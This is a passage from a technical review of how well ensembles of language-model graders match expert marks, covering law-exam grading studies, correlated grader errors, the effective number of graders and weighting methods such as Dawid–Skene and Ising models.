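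When the models were given both the rubric and the sample solution, each ensemble beat its best member on both examinations, the larger models with the median and the smaller models with the minimum. The larger models' median reached a QWK of 0.467 in criminal law, against 0.453 for the best member, and 0.881 in public law, against 0.790. The smaller models' minimum reached 0.488 in criminal law, against 0.336 for the best member, and 0.829 in public law, against 0.789. Their median also beat the best member in criminal law, at 0.365, but fell below it in public law, at 0.767.

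The larger models' results fit the idea that combining graders works best when they are about equally good. In public law their individual values were 0.785, 0.787 and 0.790, and the median gained 0.091. In criminal law one model was well ahead of the others (0.453, against 0.347 and 0.277), and the median gained 0.014.

#### What happened with less information

With less informative prompts, the ensembles often failed to beat their best member. The table shows QWK, with the values that beat the best member in bold.

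| Models and prompt | Criminal: best member | Criminal: minimum | Criminal: median | Public: best member | Public: minimum | Public: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, bare | 0.088 | **0.104** | 0.062 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.144 |
| Larger, rubric | 0.305 | **0.359** | **0.324** | 0.709 | 0.657 | **0.740** |
| Larger, solution | 0.283 | **0.319** | 0.267 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.494 |
| Smaller, rubric | 0.309 | **0.322** | 0.282 | 0.635 | 0.617 | **0.671** |
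| Smaller, solution | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.257 | 0.538 | **0.673** | **0.578** |

The smaller models with the bare prompt are not in the table. No rule improved on the best of these models, which was close to chance, at 0.065 in criminal law and 0.073 in public law.

The worst failure was in public law with the bare prompt, where the median of the larger models' grades had a QWK of 0.144, against 0.501 for DeepSeek alone. The other two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral, had QWKs of only 0.153 and 0.113, and two poor graders can outvote a good one in a median of three.

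The minimum scored 0.499 on the same marks, almost the same as DeepSeek's 0.501, and the standard deviations between runs were also close, at 0.180 and 0.181. This is most likely because DeepSeek usually gave the lowest mark, so taking the minimum amounted to using DeepSeek alone. The same seems true in public law with the sample solution, where DeepSeek scored 0.600 and the minimum 0.599. The minimum worked well in these cases because the harshest grader also happened to be the best one.

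*GradeLegal* concludes that the median tends to be more reliable for stronger ensembles, but the results above only weakly support this. With the three less informative prompts, the larger models' minimum did better than their median in all but one of six comparisons, public law with the rubric. The evidence for using the median with the larger models comes mostly from the prompt with both rubric and solution.

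The paper's text mistakenly gives the median's QWK as 0.359 for the larger models in criminal law with the rubric. In the results table, 0.359 is the minimum's value and the median's is 0.324. The best member has 0.305, so the median still beats it, but by 0.019 instead of 0.054. The value in the same sentence for public law (0.740) is the median's. The sentence therefore combines the better rule for each examination, which nobody could do without already having the expert marks.

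#### Comparison with GPT-5

None of the ensembles in the study matched the best single model. With the rubric and the solution, GPT-5 alone reached 0.599 in criminal law and 0.911 in public law, while the best ensemble results were 0.488 and 0.881. GPT-5's value in public law equals the highest agreement the study reports between two human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat every ensemble, though only narrowly in public law (0.884).

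The ensembles can still be useful to a law faculty that can't send student scripts to an outside company but can run open models on its own computers. Such a faculty should compare an ensemble with its best member after correcting that member's scores. *GradeLegal* reports Pearson correlations for some of the models, and standardising a grader's marks brings its QWK up to its correlation. In criminal law, Mistral had a QWK of 0.347 and a correlation of 0.471, so correcting its scores could raise its QWK to about 0.47, the same as the uncorrected median of all three larger models.

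That is the best case, because it assumes a correction fitted on the same 71 scripts. The ensemble would probably improve with correction too. Even so, one of the three models, once corrected, could have achieved much of what the ensemble did in criminal law. Correction would not help GPT-5, whose QWK and correlation were both 0.599, but it could help GPT-5.2 a lot, since its QWK was 0.431 and its correlation was 0.589.

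### Does shared leniency explain where the minimum won?

If the smaller models were all too generous in criminal law, the minimum would have an advantage over the median there. *GradeLegal* groups marking errors by size for GPT-5 and for each ensemble under its best rule, with the rubric and solution provided in every case. The table gives the percentage of marks in each group.

| | 2 or more too low | 1 too low | Exact | 1 too high | 2 or more too high |
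|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal law** | | | | | |
| Larger models, median | 16.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 53.5 |
| Smaller models, minimum | 29.6 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 27.7 |
| **Public law** | | | | | |
| Larger models, median | 20.8 | 2.1 | 16.7 | 35.4 | 25.0 |
| Smaller models, minimum | 37.5 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 |

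In criminal law, the median of the three larger models was at least two points too high on 53.5% of the marks and at least two points too low on only 16.4%. The median of three marks is too high only when at least two of them are, so the larger models were often too lenient on the same answer, and taking the median did not correct this.

The smaller models' minimum was much better balanced, with 45% of its marks too high and 41% too low. The minimum of three graders is well below their average, so a balanced minimum implies that the smaller models themselves marked generously. The minimum should beat the median when all the graders are lenient, so shared leniency is a convincing explanation for why it did here, by 0.488 to 0.365.

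The public law results are less clear. The smaller models' minimum was too low on 48% of marks and too high on 31%, so it overcorrected, but it still beat the median. This is compatible with mild leniency. For three equally good graders whose noise has standard deviation $s$, the minimum is too harsh but still better than the median when the graders are between $0.49\,s$ and $0.85\,s$ too lenient. With only 16 scripts, however, the difference between 48% and 31% amounts to two or three scripts.

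The main problem for the explanation is the larger models' result in criminal law. These models were clearly lenient, so the minimum should have been the best rule there too, but *GradeLegal* reports that the median was best with the full prompt. DeepSeek may again be the reason. If it still gave the lowest marks, the minimum was mostly DeepSeek's mark, and DeepSeek had become the weakest of the three in criminal law, with a QWK of 0.277. The thresholds for three equally good graders don't apply to such an ensemble. Leniency favours the minimum only if the grader that gives the lowest mark is reasonably accurate.

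A direct test would subtract each model's offset, fitted on other scripts, and compare the two rules again. If leniency is the explanation, the smaller models' minimum should lose most of its lead. *GradeLegal* mentions weighting graders by their calibration as future work.

### How much of this could be chance?

The plus-or-minus figures in *GradeLegal* cover only the variation between three runs on the same scripts. The paper gives no interval over scripts.

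Treating QWK as a correlation gives rough 95% confidence intervals. The larger models' QWK of 0.881 in public law, on 16 scripts, has an interval from about 0.68 to 0.96, which includes their best member's 0.790. The smaller models' 0.488 in criminal law, on 71 scripts, has an interval from about 0.29 to 0.65, which includes their best member's 0.336.

A paired comparison would be more precise. If the sampling errors of the two QWK values have a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, the gap of 0.152 in criminal law has a standard error of about 0.09 and is 1.7 standard errors from zero. That would be suggestive for a single comparison planned in advance, but this is the largest gain among 32 comparisons (two ensembles, two rules, four prompts and two examinations). The abstract's claim that ensembles improve agreement by up to 0.15 comes from this gap.

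The researchers also picked the best member on the same scripts, separately for each prompt and examination, so some of the selection effects favour that member rather than the ensembles.

One pattern in the runs is less likely to be due to chance. Across twelve comparisons (ten with less informative prompts, and two with smaller models and the full prompt), the minimum varied more between runs than the median in ten. For the smaller models with the full prompt in public law, the standard deviation was 0.108 for the minimum and 0.036 for the median. The minimum depends on one extreme mark per script, and extreme marks change more when a model marks again. A school that runs its graders only once would therefore be less sure of the minimum's result than of the median's.

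The expert marks are also uncertain. In a study by Hufeld, many German examiners marked the same law answers, and the harshest and most generous marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on the same scale from 0 to 18. Part of the disagreement between models and experts in *GradeLegal* would therefore probably also occur between two experts.

### GPBam's choice of the median

The study by Hufeld appears in *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from largely the same team. For the benchmark, 32 models wrote full legal opinions on 81 public-law cases from a state examination course in Passau. Three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each opinion with the course's solution and scored it from 0 to 1. The benchmark takes the median score and multiplies it by 100.

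The paper justifies using an ensemble by citing *GradeLegal*'s gain of up to 0.15 over the best member and LEXam's validation against experts, both of which used the minimum. The 0.15 gain was also on criminal law, whereas the new benchmark covers public law. On public law, the median gained 0.091 for *GradeLegal*'s larger models and lost 0.022 for its smaller ones. GPT-5 alone did better than every ensemble in *GradeLegal*, so the paper is wrong to describe *GradeLegal* as finding that several models together follow examiners more closely than any single model does.

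Zubaer and colleagues also argue for the median because their graders may differ in severity, and the median limits the influence of an unusually high or low score. The graders did differ. Averaged over the 32 models, Qwen3.6-35B gave 33.4 points, GPT-OSS-120B 28.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 24.8. Qwen and DeepSeek ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their QWK of 0.82 was the lowest of any pair at that level.

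The gap between graders also grew with the quality of the opinions. For the four weakest models, the three graders' averages were at most 4.6 points apart. For Claude Opus 5, the best model, they ranged from 70.1 to 90.5. A constant correction for each grader wouldn't remove a gap that varies with quality.

The median score largely reflects how severe the middle grader is. The 32 models' median scores average 28.5, almost the same as the 28.4 average from GPT-OSS-120B, the middle grader. If that grader is too lenient by an expert's standard, the benchmark is too, and the paper has no expert marks to test for that. This matters little for ranking models, because every pair of graders had a rank correlation of at least 0.95, but Zubaer and colleagues warn against reading the scores as examination grades.

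As a partial check, Claude Opus 5 also graded 21 of the opinions. It agreed with the median on the weak ones, but its grades fell further below the median as the median rose, by a little under half a point for each additional point. According to the paper, the three graders seem to penalise invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions less than Claude Opus 5 does. If Claude's grades are right, the three graders are all too lenient towards the better opinions, and taking the median can't correct that.

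The same 21 opinions allow a small test of the median against its members, with Claude Opus 5 standing in for an expert.

| Compared with Claude Opus 5 | Rank correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the three | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The median was close to the top on both measures but best on neither. GPT-OSS-120B's ordering of the opinions was closer to Claude's than the median's was, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strictest of the three graders on average, had a slightly higher QWK. These differences are too small to rank the graders on 21 opinions, and another language model is a poor substitute for an examiner. But no grader was best on both measures, so someone without expert marks, who can't tell which grader to trust, might reasonably accept the median.

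## Errors that graders share

Suppose a law solution deserves 9 points, but its confident style earns it 3 undeserved points from each of three graders. Their individual errors are +1, 0 and −2, so they give 13, 12 and 10. The median is 12, the mean 11.7 and the minimum 10. Without the shared error, the scores would have been 10, 9 and 7, and the median, mean and minimum would each have been 3 points lower.

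This happens with any rule that picks one of the scores or averages them, because adding the same number $u$ to every score adds $u$ to the result:

$$f(x_1 + u, \dots, x_n + u) = f(x_1, \dots, x_n) + u.$$

The choice of rule therefore affects only the graders' own noise. The shared error $u$ can be subtracted if it is the same for every answer, but subtracting a constant can't remove it if it varies, for example from +3 on one answer to −2 on the next.

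Some errors affect only some of the graders. If two graders overrate an answer because of its style and give it 12, while a third correctly gives it 9, the median is 12, the mean 11 and the minimum 9. The median is wrong when a majority makes the same mistake. The minimum stays accurate if even one grader avoids a mistake that raises scores, but a single grader can make it too low if the mistake lowers them.

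### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical argument that many voters can outperform one. Suppose an odd number of voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. Then the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as more voters are added. If $p$ is 0.68, the majority is right 76% of the time with three voters and 87% with nine.

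Graders are independent if, given the correct answer, knowing that one made a mistake doesn't help predict whether another did. Graders that never see each other's scores are still not independent if they learned the same misconception from similar training data, or if some answers are harder to grade than others. In the extreme case where all nine graders fail on the same answers, the majority is right 68% of the time, the same as each grader alone.

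The theorem also assumes equally good voters, so even with independence it doesn't guarantee that a majority will beat the best voter. If three independent graders are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time.

### The effective number of graders

Between full independence and identical errors, it helps to know how many independent graders an ensemble is worth. Let $k$ graders have errors with the same standard deviation $s$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two graders' errors. In the model of a grader's errors from the first section, $r$ is the share of the error variance that comes from the shared error. The error of the mean then has the variance

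$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right) = s^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

With $n$ independent graders it would be $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of graders*, a formula that survey statisticians owe to Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

For nine graders with an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent graders is $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$. Adding more graders of the same kind can't raise this number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

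| Graders, with $r = 0.391$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

The formula applies to the mean of the graders' scores. With normally distributed errors, the median of three such graders is equivalent to 1.51 independent graders, compared with 1.68 for the mean. These figures count graders of average accuracy for the ensemble, so an ensemble equivalent to two graders can still be less accurate than one good grader. The formula also doesn't account for leniency that all the graders share.

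Asking the same model repeatedly can add very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the error correlation within single-model ensembles on the LLMBar benchmark at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula, any number of votes from one of these Qwen3 models is worth at most 1.06 independent votes, and any number from one of the MiniMax models is worth at most 1.5.

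### When a second grader improves on the first

Suppose you have one good grader and are thinking of averaging its scores with those of a worse one. Both are unbiased. The better grader's errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the worse one's $qs$, and the correlation between them is $r$. The mean of the two has an error variance of

$$\frac{s^2 + q^2s^2 + 2rqs^2}{4},$$

which is below the better grader's $s^2$ exactly when

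$$q^2 + 2rq < 3.$$

Adding the worse grader helps as long as its errors are less than $\sqrt{r^2+3} - r$ times as large as the better one's, where $r$ is the correlation between the two graders' errors. If the errors are independent, the limit is 1.73, so a grader that is typically off by 3 points can still improve the scores of one that is typically off by 2. The limit falls to 1.23 at a correlation of 0.6 and to 1.05 at 0.9, where the two graders must be almost equally good.

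If one of three graders is better than the other two, and those two are equally accurate, the mean beats the best grader when $q$ is below $2/(1+r)$. The median's limit has no such simple formula, but it can be calculated for normally distributed errors.

| Correlation $r$ | Mean of two | Mean of three | Median of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| 0.6 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

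To beat the best single grader, the median needs graders slightly closer in accuracy than the mean does, because two weak graders can outvote a strong one. But the choice between median and mean matters much less than how correlated the graders' errors are. When graders share most of their error, adding a third barely loosens the accuracy requirement, and even an ensemble that meets it gains little. At a correlation of 0.9, the mean of three equally good graders has an error variance only 7% below that of one.

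### Nine graders and 3,000 ambiguous sentences

Guneet Kohli of Apple measured these correlations in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026. The study used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. In MNLI and SNLI, two of its parts, annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the third, they chose which of two explanations fits a story better. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of the three parts, with equal shares of low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators, and counted the most common human label as correct.

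Nine models from seven companies labelled every item, and the ensemble's answer was their majority vote. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Because labelling sentences differs from grading answers, the study also included 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the grader picks the better of two responses.

To estimate how well independent graders would have done, Kohli tabulated how often each model gave each label for each correct label, separately for the three levels of human disagreement. A simulation then drew nine independent votes per item from these tables and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times for each item. The simulated graders make as many mistakes as the real ones, but their mistakes coincide only as much as the correct label and the level of human disagreement explain.

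| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of graders | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Simulated independent ensemble | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Real ensemble | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The real ensemble scored 7 to 22 points lower than the simulated one. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items out of 1,000, and a tie-breaking rule decided the vote on 11 MNLI items. The study chose the best member using the test items, which inflates that member's score. But even if all nine graders were equally good, the expected inflation would be only about 1.4 points on SNLI and 1.1 on AlphaNLI, and the best member led the ensemble by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

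The graders all gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and on 9.1% of those they were wrong.

Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The error correlation between two models was only 0.05 higher when they came from the same company, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93, apparently because the best models fail on the same hard items. Changing the prompt wording, label order or temperature had almost no effect. Having the models reason in writing first raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 69.2%.

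#### Shared mistakes or ambiguous items?

Many of the items have no clear answer. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine graders got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. A grader that rejects a label chosen by only 45 of 100 people may not have made a meaningful mistake.

Kohli also calculated an effective number for humans by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100. It was 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The LLMs' numbers are about half as high, which Kohli takes as evidence that LLMs have a problem humans don't. But the human figures also show how much correlation ambiguity alone can produce. The ten labels are drawn independently, so they can't share a blind spot, yet they behave like only four to six independent votes because each is likely to differ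 from the most common label on an ambiguous item. Ambiguity must also cause some of the correlation between the models.

But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine graders were still worth only 2.67 independent graders on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

Shared blind spots are harder to separate from shared difficulty. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI when the simulation used three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% when it used ten. The true share is probably higher, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find difficult. The distinction matters for understanding the models, but not for choosing between an ensemble and its best member, because both problems hurt a majority vote.

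Newer models' mistakes might be less similar to one another, or more similar if the better models increasingly fail only on the hardest items.

### Thirty-two graders

A group of 32 graders was also worth only about two, no more than the nine. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets. By the formula above, the 32 graders were worth 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

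Li and colleagues object that this way of counting discards information. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, the second and third labels count as equally wrong. They therefore compared the share of graders choosing each label with the share of the 100 annotators who chose it, and worked out how many randomly drawn human labels would match the annotators' shares equally well. The results were 2.30, 3.75 and 3.44, so even at reproducing the range of human opinion, the 32 models did about as well as two to four people.

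More models would hardly have changed this. If additional graders resembled the existing ones, the three figures could never exceed 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66.

Another measure gave 4.24, 6.46 and 6.50, but it reflects only how varied the graders' deviations from the human labels are, not how large. Li and colleagues construct an example in which the ensemble's error increases as this variety increases.

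Choosing ensemble members for their differences may work better than adding more of them. For ensembles of five and seven, the study started with the most accurate models and tried replacing one or two. In every case it found a swap that raised both the ensemble's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the variety of its errors, by 25% to 56%. The models removed ranked between 1st and 6th for accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. This fits the idea that the top models largely duplicate one another. But the study searched thousands of ensembles for each result and measured the gains on the same 1,000 items, so the accuracy gains of 1 to 11 items could easily be luck.

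### Agreement with each other and agreement with people

Raters who agree may all be right, or they may all be judging something other than quality. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tried to distinguish these cases using 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored each answer on task quality (whether it met the stated requirements), acceptable language and hallucinations. Task quality is the easiest of the three to verify. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

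| | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On language and hallucinations, the models agreed with each other about as much as the human raters agreed with each other, but the models agreed much less with the human raters. Judged only by their agreement with each other, the models would have seemed as good as human raters.

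#### From one grader to five

The study then averaged the scores of up to five models. It compared each person and each ensemble with the average of the other two people, using the leave-one-out comparison described earlier. The results are angles whose cosine is the correlation, so a smaller angle means closer agreement. Averaging five models instead of using one reduced the angle by 7.6 to 9.5 degrees. The next table converts the angles to correlations.

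| | Average model | Best model | Mean of five | Left-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The mean of five models clearly beat the best single model on two of the three criteria and roughly tied with it on language, where the best model was far ahead of the average one. This is a better result for ensembles than anything in Kohli's data. One likely reason is that the models' errors on the two subjective criteria were less correlated than the 0.35 correlation between their scores suggests, since part of that correlation comes from the models detecting the same quality. Averaging also keeps more information than a majority vote.

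The ensemble did less well against people. It came closer to the reference than the left-out person on task quality, but not on language or hallucinations, even though five models were being compared with one person. If the researchers had measured the ensemble against the average of all three people but each person against a single colleague, the ensemble would have looked better than a human on all three criteria.

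Mukherjee and colleagues also conclude that no ensemble of such models, however large, would match the left-out person on the two subjective criteria. This is probably too pessimistic. They assume that each added model brings about 0.6 times the improvement of the one before. The earlier formula for a grader's correlation with the average of several experts also applies to an average of several models, and it implies that the improvements shrink more slowly. Fitting it to the study's results for four and five models gives limits of about 0.44 for language and 0.47 for hallucinations, slightly above the human values of 0.43 and 0.44. Both extrapolations from five models to infinitely many are unreliable, but in both the gains shrink quickly and the limit depends on what the models have in common.

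### When all the graders accept a false claim

The minimum requires unanimity, so it misses only the errors that all the graders share. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, counted these errors for three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) that judged whether claims were true without looking anything up. The researchers created the false claims by changing a number, a name or an attribute in true ones. The table covers the false claims that GPT-4o, a stronger model, recognised as false.

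| Change | False claims | All three accepted | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 214 | 15.9% | 5.1% |
| Name | 286 | 3.1% | 0.17% |
| Attribute | 296 | 0.3% | 0.006% |

The ratio between the last two columns rises from 3 to 18 to 55, but the last ratio is based on a single claim. The absolute rate is more important for a user, and it was by far the highest for numbers, where the ratio was lowest.

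Across all the claims with numbers, requiring unanimity still cut the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% under a majority vote to 20.1%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 58.1% to 27.3%. Sending only disputed claims to a human would not have caught the remaining false claims, because the graders all accepted them.

Unanimous acceptance of false numbers and names disappeared when the same three models received a trustworthy reference text with each claim. This was an easy test, since the reference directly contradicted the changed detail. But on 190 false scientific claims, where the references were original research abstracts, unanimous acceptance also fell from 10 claims to none. The correlation between the graders' errors fell too, though not to zero. The references worked mainly by making each grader better, which left fewer errors to share. Adding more graders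 without references would not have had this effect. Nor would using larger models, since three with up to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 claims.

### Whether weighting the graders helps

A majority vote treats a weak grader like a strong one and counts near-duplicates as separate opinions. Weights could in principle correct both.

The classic method for estimating graders' reliability without expert labels is Dawid–Skene, from 1979. It starts by treating the majority label as correct and estimates each grader's error rates against it. It then re-estimates the most probable labels, giving more weight to graders that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. But it assumes that graders' errors are independent given the true label. Graders that make the same mistakes look reliable because they agree with a consensus they helped create.

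Kohli tried Dawid–Skene alongside two methods that learn weights from labelled items. One weights graders by accuracy, and the other also accounts for correlations between their errors. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
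| Weighted by correlation | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best member | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Dawid–Skene and the accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent ensemble. The correlation-based weights closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the graders, not in how they are combined. The last row partly contradicts this, because giving all the weight to the best grader is also a way of combining them, and on SNLI it would have closed 46% of the gap. Weighting votes by accuracy has little effect because the weights are nearly equal. On MNLI the graders' accuracies range from 64% to 72%, so the best grader's vote counts only about 1.1 times as much as the worst one's.

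With two graders one can calculate how much the best possible weights achieve. In the notation used earlier, the weight that minimises the error variance is, for the worse grader,

$$w = \frac{1 - rq}{1 + q^2 - 2rq}.$$

If the correlation $r$ is 0.6 and the worse grader's errors are $q = 1.5$ times as large as the better grader's, the worse grader should get a weight of 7%. The error variance is then 0.7% lower than the better grader's alone, while a plain average would have raised it by 26%. Good weights therefore prevent most of the harm a weak, correlated grader can do, but adding that grader still helps very little. Once $q$ exceeds $1/r$, the best weight is negative, and the ideal rule subtracts some of the worse grader's score to cancel the shared error. This can work with plenty of expert marks but is unreliable with few.

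#### Discounting correlated votes

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) are more optimistic. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, they describe votes with an *Ising model*, which has one parameter for each grader's tendency to vote yes and one for each pair's tendency to vote alike. If each pair's tendency to vote alike is the same on true and false items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the correlations. If it differs, which graders agree is also evidence of whether the item is true.

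They prove that ignoring this evidence can make the combined verdict much less accurate, however many graders there are. In their simplest example, each grader votes yes half the time whether the item is positive or negative, so a single vote carries no information. On negative items the votes split roughly evenly, but on positive items most graders vote the same way, sometimes yes and sometimes no. A rule that assumes independence does no better than chance, while a rule that uses how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfect as the number of graders grows. The example is artificial, but a second theorem extends the result to graders that are individually better than chance.

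In August 2026, Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reported results for ten graders on three yes-or-no tasks. Its method learned only from the graders' votes, without human labels.

| Accuracy | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.912 |
| Toxicity | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.792 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.561 | 0.737 | 0.806 |

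These are large improvements of 7 to 10 percentage points over the better of the two simple votes. (The article's "9% to 14%" are relative gains.) These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that no method of combining votes can help much. But Amazon Science doesn't report how the best of the ten graders did alone. On the summaries, where a plain majority was barely better than chance, a single good grader could well have beaten all three methods.

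#### Separating quality from shared bias

For numerical scores, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove the shared error itself. They split the correlations among the graders' scores into links between particular graders and a few factors that influence many graders. They treat the strongest factor as quality and the others as biases, such as favoring long answers, and weight each grader by how strongly its scores depend on the quality factor.

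The study used 11 to 20 small models, each with at most 14 billion parameters. On all six scoring datasets, *CARE* had a lower average error than a majority vote, a plain mean and two more elaborate methods. The headline error reduction of 26.8% is relative to the majority vote on one dataset. Compared with the strongest alternative on each dataset, the reduction was between 3% and 25%. For yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, one of the method's two versions had the highest accuracy on five of six datasets, but which version did best varied. On one of these datasets, a set of human preferences, one version reached 69.5% and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for the majority vote.

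Two details make the comparison less favourable to the method. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of the data to tune the method's settings, so the reported results used some human labels even though the method itself doesn't need them. The main results also have no row for the best single grader, which a user could have picked instead using those labels.

As with the other methods that use no expert marks, the scores alone can't show whether the strongest shared factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when in doubt, and the Indian-language data show why. The main factor behind the five models' scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.67 for task quality, but only 0.41 to 0.43 for language and hallucinations. In a second dataset, of health advice that 14 models graded in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, the correlation was between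 0.07 and 0.19, depending on the criterion. A method that treated this factor as quality would have given the most weight to the graders whose scores best reflected what the models had in common.

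## Tests of panels against their strongest member in other tasks

Most tests of ensembles don't involve examinations. In an early test from 2024, Verga and colleagues combined three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared them with GPT-4, a large model outside the ensemble. Each grader saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The ensemble returned the majority verdict. The table shows agreement with human annotators on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

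| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (outsider) | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Ensemble | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The ensemble beat its best member on two of the three sets, by 0.014 and 0.004, and lost to it on the third by 0.006. The best member varied between sets. Haiku was the best single grader across all three, with an average kappa of 0.839, against 0.845 for the ensemble.

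The ensemble's lead over GPT-4 is larger but depends on the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which cut the ensemble's lead there from 0.136 to 0.038.

In another test, the graders compared chatbots' answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ensemble averaged their scores. Verga and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The ensemble's Kendall correlation with the leaderboard was 0.778, against 0.730 for its best member. This is the paper's largest such gain, but it is based on very few chatbots. The study lists nine models, and with nine, reversing the order of one pair changes the correlation by 0.056.

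The ensemble had a clearer advantage in scoring models evenly, which matters to anyone who uses graders to compare them. On multi-step questions from HotpotQA, the researchers measured the difference between each grader's accuracy figure for a model and the human annotators' figure. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 points for the ensemble, lower than for any single grader, and 6.1 points for GPT-3.5.

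### When the other members overrule the best one

A vote of three gives the same verdict as its best member unless the other two agree against it. For yes-or-no verdicts, the vote's accuracy minus the best member's is therefore

$$P(\text{best wrong, both others right}) - P(\text{best right, both others wrong}).$$

The vote wins if the other two are right more than half the time when they overrule the best member. Suppose all three err independently, the best member is right with probability $a$, and each of the others with probability $p$. The vote then wins when $(1-a)\,p^2 > a\,(1-p)^2$, or

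$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}.$$

A grader that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Two independent graders improve on it if each is right more than 75% of the time, or has odds better than 3 to 1.

The median of three scores equals the best member's score when that score is in the middle. Otherwise it equals whichever of the other two scores is closer to the best member's. The median can improve on the best member only if enough of these changes are towards the expert mark.

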